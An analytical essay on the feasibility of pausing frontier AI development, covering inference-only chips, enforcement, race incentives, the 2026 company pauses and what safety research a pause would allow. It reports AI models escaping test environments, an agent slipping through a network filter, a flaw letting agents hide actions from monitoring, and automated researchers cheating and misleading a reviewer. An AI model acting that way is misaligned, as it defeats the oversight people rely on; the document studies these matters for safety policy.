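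A cap on training also leaves developers free to get more out of the models they have. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can sometimes match frontier models if its user runs enough inference, for instance by having it reason at length or try a problem many times. Peter Barnett accepts this but notes that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. He thinks inference weakens a training cap without making it useless, at least until someone finds a way to get the same results with less compute.

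### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would be built into the chips. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, explained the proposal to Nautilus and summarised it in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which would lack some of the operations that training needs or would run only approved models. Governments would register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was using them for frontier training, and phase them out as the new chips arrived. People could still use AI, and some training-capable chips could remain at internationally governed sites for declared research. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think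 such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

It is plausible that chips could be built to run models well but train them poorly, because training and inference use hardware differently. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, find that when a model generates text, a mainstream graphics chip uses only a few percent of its arithmetic capacity but needs much more memory than it has. They were writing about cost, but their finding suggests that a chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory could meet both requirements.

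A more extreme version etches a single model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a working chip from Taalas, a Toronto company, which claims the chip generates text 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200. Nobody had published independent tests. The chip's model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion weights, while a frontier model may have trillions. So the approach works for a small model, but a version for frontier models is still only a design.

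ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, from the Finnish trade press, raises a safety objection to fixing models in silicon: nobody can correct or replace such a model without making a new chip. If researchers found a dangerous flaw three years into the pause, every one of those chips would contain it. ETN overstates this a little, because the Taalas chip has some rewritable memory that can hold small adjustments, but inspectors would then have to worry about what people put in that memory. Inference-only chips that can load any approved model avoid the problem and would be the better choice.

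The changeover is a more serious difficulty, because until the new chips replace the old ones, a hardwired pause relies on the same searches and inspections as any other. Fithian says the verification tools will probably take some time to become reliable. He argues that they need not be perfect, since a violator would have to misuse a huge fleet of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the plan needs a good enough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. They also warn that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a competing model. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

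The claim about a decade is the most doubtful. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100 times as much training compute as Astra. With today's methods, training it would require about 10 million chips of the kind OpenAI used, running for the same four to six months, and nobody could hide that. If methods improve threefold a year, the number of chips falls to about 41,000 after five years and about 170 after ten. Inspectors could probably find a cluster of 41,000 chips but would have little hope of finding one of 170. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, though, a violator would still need more than 170,000 chips after a decade.

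A hardwired pause could therefore last ten years if governments also slowed research a great deal, and perhaps five if they did not. It has a large advantage over a cap on compute because it stops the supply of training chips from growing. In Gan's model, the agreement weakens because the supply of compute keeps growing. A hardwired pause would also leave fewer unused training chips to feed a jump in capability when the pause ended.

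### How imperfect enforcement can be

No pause can be enforced perfectly, so what matters is how much cheating a pause can survive. In the example of Ines and Tom, the risk was 20 percent without a pause, 10 percent with one that holds and 25 percent with one that fails. That example treated all failures alike. But if enforcers catch a violator in time, the others can resume work, and the risk should return to roughly 20 percent. It rises to 25 percent only if a violation goes unnoticed for too long.

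On these numbers, a pause with no detection lowers the risk as long as the chance of serious cheating is below 67 percent. If enforcers catch half of all violations in time, that limit rises to 80 percent. If an unnoticed violation is much worse and raises the risk to 40 percent, a pause without detection lowers the risk only when the chance of cheating is below 33 percent. Catching half the violations in time raises that limit to 50 percent, and catching nine in ten raises it to 83 percent.

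Whether mediocre enforcement is good enough depends on how bad an unnoticed violation would be, which depends mostly on breakout time. A violator that starts far from dangerous capability, with few chips, may never reach it before the pause ends. One that starts with a model capable of doing most of AI research could reach it while everyone else is paused, and the careful developers would have given up their lead for nothing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that this loss may be smaller than people fear. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, so even if limits on compute slowed American developers, they would probably give up only part of their lead.

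Enforcement can itself do harm, but at the scale of today's frontier it would not need the exhaustive surveillance that Max Hodak expected of a ban. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That was probably an undercount, but governments already inspect far more banks and food factories. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, about the power used by a cluster of 100 H100s, and a cluster that small need not be in a recognisable data centre. If methods keep improving threefold a year, enforcers will have to police clusters of that size within a decade even under a hardwired pause, and Hodak's claim will be much more plausible.

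## Whether every leading developer would comply

A pause also depends on whether all the leading developers would join, and stay in when each could gain by continuing development. Inspectors can catch a signatory that cheats, but they can do nothing about a developer that never signed. Catastrophe here means losing control of any developer's AI.

### The race objection

The race objection to the 2023 letter concerns which developers would comply. A developer that stops because campaigners ask it to probably already worries about safety. If the worried developers stop and the others carry on, a developer that worries less will build the next frontier model. Karnofsky feared something like this in 2023, even though he wanted the whole world to pause.

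In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong reader put rough numbers on the objection to Anthropic pausing alone. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and a 60 percent chance if another company does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. If it pauses for long enough to lose that chance, the risk is 40 percent. To avoid raising the overall risk, Anthropic's pause would have to reduce the risk from the remaining companies by a quarter.

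The result depends on the gap between 20 and 40 percent. If Anthropic's rivals were as careful as Anthropic, its absence would not raise the risk. Not everyone thinks Anthropic is much safer than its rivals. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, notes that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but he thinks it is worth it because a leader can pull its rivals towards better safety practices.

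Anthropic promised in its responsible scaling policy to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with this policy will pause when it has little to lose and race when the competition is close, which is when it is most likely to rush. It also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

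### What each side gains by carrying on

Gan gives the temptation a precise form. In his example, two countries each choose whether to pause or advance, and neither can see what the other is doing:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 for each | 0.6 for the country, 3.2 for its rival |
| Country advances | 3.2 for the country, 0.6 for its rival | 1.0 for each |

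In a simple model, two countries each value survival at 1 and full control of the most powerful AI at a further 4. They share that control equally unless one gets ahead in secret. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, but a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

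A country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, though both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes AI companies as being in the same position.

The dilemma depends on what the players believe, so it is weaker than it looks. If each country valued control at less than 2 instead of 4, neither would want to break a pause that the other was keeping. The same is true if both believe that advancing alone carries a 35 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 percent, because the payoff from advancing is then 2.45. A high estimate of the risk therefore helps a pause hold, provided leaders on both sides share it.

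An agreement can also fail because governments fear a race too much. When Gan uses the much higher risks from a borrowed takeoff scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. Its threat to resume is therefore not credible, and monitoring doesn't deter cheating. In that version, an agreement becomes workable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and monitoring becomes too expensive about four months later.

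If each side commits to pause only when the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, they can only pause together or race together, and both do better by pausing together. If a side can race in secret, it is again tempted to cheat. Monitoring then has to be good enough that a side expects to do worse by cheating than by pausing. With Gan's payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching cheating in time would be enough.

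Even with good monitoring, a pause requires participants to believe that the others will join. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, because a country that expects its rival to advance should advance too. A promise to pause if others do can therefore go unused for years. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of its rivals would never pause.

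Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, is usually named as the rival who would not comply. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, one sceptic says there is "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never accept one, even leaving China aside. Musk did post "Dario is right" after Dario Amodei's September essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), but the post didn't commit him to anything.

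### How far ahead the leaders are

How much a developer risks by pausing depends on how close its rivals are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei gave these figures to show that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small. But other estimates of the American lead over China are no larger. ChinaTalk puts it at six or seven months, and Gan cites the AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months.

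The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is harder to express in months. Axios reported in the summer that the gap was narrowing. On Artificial Analysis's index of test results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, 6 to 12 months is a reasonable guess for their lag as well. A later pause could not recall open-weight models that had already been released.

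A developer's public releases can also understate its lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up a significant part of the company's several-month lead. A rival comparing released models at the time would have underestimated that lead.

On these figures, an American company that stops alone for a few months will probably lose the lead to another American company. The United States as a whole could stop for perhaps half a year without losing its lead, and possibly much longer if Chinese developers rely on American work.

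### Whether followers can advance without a leader

Followers learn from leaders by reading published research, training their own models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), and possibly stealing model weights. On this basis, *America First*, an essay from August 2026, questions whether the United States needs China's agreement. If Chinese progress depends on the American frontier, an American pause would slow China too.

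Gan turns this into a formula. Let u be the speed a follower gets from copying, divided by the speed it gets from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. The time it needs to catch up, divided by its original lag, is then

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

A follower that copies nothing catches up in as much time as it was behind. One that gets about 80 percent of its progress from copying (u = 3.9) takes twice as long, so a six-month lead lasts a year. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, and the follower has to finish with its own research.

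Gan inferred the 80 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up. His formula shows how copying could make a lead last longer than it seems, but it is not independent evidence that China depends that much on copying. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China would have to push the frontier forward by itself.

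This argument does little to support a pause by a single company. If Anthropic stops while OpenAI and Google continue, Chinese developers can copy OpenAI and Google. The argument supports an American pause that covers every American frontier company.

Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A lone leader that stops for more than a year loses its lead, but Gan estimates that a joint pause of 24 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent.

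These results assume that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from the other one, for example by stopping it from building anything similar. If both countries have to get through takeoff safely, the 12-month American pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. An advocate of acting alone must therefore explain what the United States would do about China after finishing first.

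Two of the AI Futures Project's designs for slowing American companies also do badly in Gan's model. The cap on monthly risk and the rule that research must rely on older models both lower the risk from American AI. But with China racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the rule raises it to 87 percent. Both slow companies down late in takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up while the leader is still moving slowly. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay out and lower the risk to 41 percent. The AI Futures Project prefers the cap because it saves time for the late stage, so Gan's result directly contradicts its reasoning. However, the group would relax its cap if China sped up, and Gan holds the cap fixed.

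### Why an agreement between countries wears out

An agreement between two countries can weaken even if both keep it. Chips go on accumulating during the pause, so in Gan's model a follower that starts to cheat later has more compute and overtakes sooner. Inspectors then have to find it faster, and paying for that leaves less of the agreement's value:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to overtake | Average time inspectors may take to find a secret programme and still deter it | Value of the agreement to each country after paying for monitoring |
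|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a programme have a 32 percent chance of finding it in its first 12 months, which is enough to deter cheating at the start. After two years, they have to be about twice as fast to deter it. The agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19, when the last column falls below 1.0, the value of racing to each country. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but by then both governments would be better off racing.

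The problem is worse when the countries are evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could overtake it in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring the follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two such countries could never reach an agreement at Gan's standard monitoring cost, though they could at half that cost. If the two are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not enough to win.

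Gan writes about countries, but American companies are a few months apart in AI development and have comparable resources, so by his logic an agreement among them would be especially fragile. Unlike countries, though, they are all subject to one government, which can send auditors into each of them.

Gan's remedies either slow cheating or make the agreement more valuable. If both countries commit to equal safety research and inspectors check it, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and the agreement lasts until about month 25. Governments could also tighten inspections over time or plan an earlier restart. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international proposal, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's baseline, keeping an agreement would stop being worthwhile less than a third of the way through that pause.

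All these numbers are judgments. Gan took the length of takeoff, its risks, the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and he chose the values countries place on survival and control himself. He warns that month 19 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. He also treats being overtaken at the paused frontier as a decisive loss, yet in the same model a leader that resumed on schedule after 36 months would still finish takeoff first. The finding that holds when he changes the assumptions is that the time to react shrinks if chips keep accumulating. An agreement that froze the number of chips would prevent most of that reduction.

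### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused twice. The first time, it stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Kahn (2026) put the pause at two weeks. The largest run OpenAI had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

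The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, while ChatGPT ran as normal. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

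OpenAI also held back a model, dropping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But by Thanksgiving it had released GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*), which Mowshowitz called the latest frontier model on 3 December (*AI #197*, 2026).

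Anthropic also slowed down. After finding that its models had escaped from external test environments three times, it suspended some training over the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability. In November it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay, which was mainly to protect the company's model weights and improve alignment. Better security would also make it harder for followers to copy Anthropic, so the company may regain some of the lead it lost by delaying.

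Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Another Google model, Gemini Neon, impressed early users in November. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

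Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Race officials can see every car and penalise anyone who breaks the rule, but no one had that role for the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down because of concerns about their own models and security, and each has restarted, or will restart, when it decides it is ready.

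The race objection is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". But OpenAI had the latest frontier model again within two months. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that companies will pause for days or weeks without waiting for others. They are little evidence about whether companies would do so for six months, which would use up a typical lead.

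### What outsiders could check

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The testing groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

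Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A LessWrong reader wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training and would now use its chips for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing.

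Some better evidence comes from the listing documents Anthropic gave investors before its shares began trading in November, which state that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action, so even Tech Trenches believes that it postponed something. Securities law may be one of the more useful tools available for verifying pauses by companies with public shareholders, though it was not designed for that and would not catch a misleading choice of starting date for a pause.

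Anthropic's rule about waiting 14 days before using a new model for capability research is harder to check. It exempts alignment and security work, the company decides which work is exempt, and nobody has promised to publish a log of what the model did. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability research in a way that outsiders could apply. They would include doubtful cases, since wrongly restricting some harmless work matters less than letting real capability work through, and ignore activities that use very little compute. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. No company could evade it, but it would leave no room for safety research.

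Evaluators can measure the pace of a company's progress if the company gives them access. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the capability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An agreement on pace would need someone to report something close to this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's conclusion.

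Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies. He also thought the companies should use the time to put in the serious preventative controls that still seemed to be missing.

### Agreements so far

In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They called for it immediately because they expected AI to move faster than governments. Nearly three months later, OpenAI said it still did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

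On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Auditors could eventually check a pause, but the accord does not commit any company to one. Its signatories do include xAI and Meta, whose heads sceptics tend to name as the ones who would refuse to pause.

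Agreement between the two governments is at an earlier stage. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel lets one side warn the other about an AI system that has escaped control, but neither side has to limit anything.

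The channel could still develop further, and the Center for American Progress argued before the summit that the two countries could use it to gain the time needed to control AI. If China's government agreed to limits, it could impose them at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China already requires developers to register and test their models, and thinks this has not dramatically slowed innovation. But Beijing may not want limits on capability, and there is much suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a pause in June, soon after filing to sell shares.

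The newest proposals date from 30 November, when Amodei outlined his law and OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds. Pachocki had paved the way for OpenAI's proposal on 22 November by suggesting that developers promise not to cross common limits, measured partly by perplexity, until people can monitor AI behaviour much better than they can now. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives some of the figures OpenAI released with his suggestion. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit just above that range would be an obvious place to start. Publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, a small disadvantage that it accepted before anyone else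 had.

Pachocki's proposal does not specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. According to The Vanguard USA, neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposal.

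## Whether the time gained would make AI safer

Even a pause that every developer kept would do little good if nobody learned anything during it. In this section, catastrophe means losing control of AI, which safety research would have to make less likely. Amodei thinks the people who proposed slowing down in 2023 had no answer to the obvious question, "what would you do with the extra time?"

### Whether there is anything to study

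Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to show the failures that matter. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Researchers can now examine why a group of agents attacked Hugging Face, which they could not have done with GPT-4.

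Amodei's criticism is a little unfair to the 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted to write safety protocols and set up regulators, neither of which required better models. He himself now counts public debate about AI among the uses of extra time.

His answer also supports a halt, though he rejects one for other reasons. If current models offer almost endless insight, researchers could spend a year or two studying them without getting a newer one.

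Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think the most important work does not depend on frontier models. According to Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, they doubt that even today's geniuses are clever enough to solve alignment. They would therefore use a pause to increase human intelligence and leave the problem to the people made smarter. On this view, Amodei's gold mine is of little use, because nobody can yet do much with what it contains.

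### Research on models that already exist

A pause would most clearly help research that needs a model to stay the same long enough for people to understand it. Interpretability, for example, tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He warned that AI was ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly. If developers stopped training stronger models, interpretability researchers could catch up.

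Correcting failures that researchers already know how to measure also needs only existing models, and there is some evidence of how fast it can go. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems could do this research themselves on ten failures, including deception, power seeking, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

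Each AI researcher read earlier work and the results of the other four, proposed a training method, and had about half an hour on one chip to try it. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the failure, using questions the AI researchers never saw. It disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The rules also banned copying answers from a stronger model.

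The best methods reduced all ten failures on an extra test whose scores the AI researchers had not been trying to improve. These methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When an automated auditor tried to provoke each failure in conversation, the corrected models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At about $4 an hour for each AI researcher, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the training chips, while a person's eight hours cost up to $1,200. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea made no clear difference.

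Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI team's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped it. The corrections were also partial. In the sycophancy runs that the paper reports in most detail, the full system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. In one of those runs, removing the review of published research cut the figure from 29 to 21 percent, which suggests that the AI researchers were drawing on years of human work.

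Time is not the main constraint on fixing failures like these, because a team that can try 150 methods in two days does not need six months to find a good one. Extra time would be more useful for failures that nobody can yet measure.

### Research that needs stronger models

Chen and colleagues took one small step towards aligning a stronger model by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65 percent in the automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

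This result is weak evidence about a model far stronger than its trainer. Sonnet scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus scored 158. Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early Opus had already had some training relevant to alignment. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

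The failures people fear most may also be missing from today's models, or too rare for anyone to have written a test, which leaves an AI researcher with nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a program to predict each generation's failures from information about the previous one. During a pause, the program could learn from past generations, but nobody could check its prediction about the next one.

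AI systems that are better at research might also be harder to trust. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a banned plan. None of the methods the team reported came from these 39 attempts. But Opus 4.8 was not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system could tamper with the scoring. On problems where people cannot easily recognise a right answer, they could mistake its errors for progress.

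A long pause at one level of capability would therefore hold back some of the most needed research. Carlsmith, much as Karnofsky would, would address this with a series of pauses, so that researchers could study a stronger model after each one and would not need to solve the whole problem in advance.

Rival countries would find it hard to arrange a pause that lets development continue in approved stages. An international body would need to examine a developer's methods before approving the next stage, and the United States would expect the body's Chinese members to pass those methods home, where any secret project could use them to advance faster. A permanent halt would avoid this problem because nobody would need approval to continue, but it would leave researchers with only the old models.

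### Research that needs compute or time to think

Some safety research needs a great deal of compute. The hardest failures may appear only when AI systems work on their own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe a failure reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore think safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This is a reason to slow capability research, provided safety researchers can still use the chips.

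The simplest stop proposed by the AI Futures Project would not let AI companies use their chips for safety research, because any chips not serving outside customers would have to stay idle. The group would like to reserve some compute for this research, but thinks doing so would complicate enforcement. It would also ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its rule that AI research must rely on older models, but might drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to evade.

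MIRI's draft treaty would leave more room for small experiments. Suppose each of the 1,601 attempts in the study by Chen and colleagues had run for a full half hour on a chip that does 10^15 operations per second. Together they would have used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, far less than the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows for further training of a single existing model. Long runs with frontier models would use much more, mostly for inference.

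A pause would help research that relies on human thinking, which doesn't need new models or many chips, but this research needs the longest pause. Carlsmith notes that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so relying on them would take a very long time if the problem is hard. He expects increasing human intelligence through biology to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop and apply the techniques, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at human speed.

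Copying a human brain into software might remove that last limit, because the copies could work quickly and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks this is far off, though AI could speed it up. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He also notes that enhanced humans might seek power for themselves, which is one of the dangers that aligning AI is meant to prevent.

The plan that depends least on frontier models would therefore be hard to complete during a pause that governments could enforce. Carlsmith thinks limits on compute could probably hold for at least a few years, and even a hardwired pause might last only five to ten. He expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway. AI systems would have to do much of the work in that time, so he would have the rules allow them enough inference and access to capable models.

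### Telling safety research from capability research

If a pause allows safety research to continue, regulators have to distinguish it from capability research, but the AI Futures Project expects companies to know far more than regulators about what each experiment is for. Much research also mixes the two. For example, Chen and colleagues built a system that lets a team of AI researchers share results and compete to raise a model's test scores. They used it to make models safer and published the code, but somebody could use much the same system to make a model better at programming.

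This is why the group would make companies publish the work they do with their 25 percent safety share. Auditors would mainly need to check that the work had been published. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to outside safety organisations. Exceptions agreed beforehand could let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have complete records and would ensure that any advance in capability became public.

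The group is unsure how much research companies should have to publish, because companies will keep their best code out of published experiments, and results from older code may not apply to the systems they run. Alternatively, auditors could check that the work was safety research and estimate how much it would benefit the company's own models. The government would then adjust the required share.

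Even honest safety research can advance capability. In its forecasts, the group assumes that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. In its example, companies have only 5 percent left for capability research, so the safety work would double the effective amount. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, capability research would then go about 41 percent faster than it would on that 5 percent alone. Publishing the safety work would also give foreign developers any capability advances that came out of it. That would partly defeat one of the group's reasons for slowing American companies, which is to leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

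### Who should give up the compute

Compute for safety research has to be taken from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. His example company starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The risks again come from the AI Futures Project's example, in which the chance of losing control at full speed is 75 percent.

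If the compute comes from customers, they get less service during takeoff, but new models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, better models arrive later. Takeoff also ends later, which delays the point when chips used for research could start serving customers. But safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability.

Whether to take compute only from customers or also from capability research depends mainly on how many of the freed chips customers could use after takeoff. In Gan's baseline case, it is better to take compute only from customers if they could then use more than about 63.5 percent of the company's total. If they could use less, they would lose little from delay, and the company should take compute from capability research too.

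Suppose the company takes compute for safety research from customer services, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during takeoff. The company can then raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. If it uses most of the extra compute early, the risk falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers, because early discoveries protect against every later danger. This schedule starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

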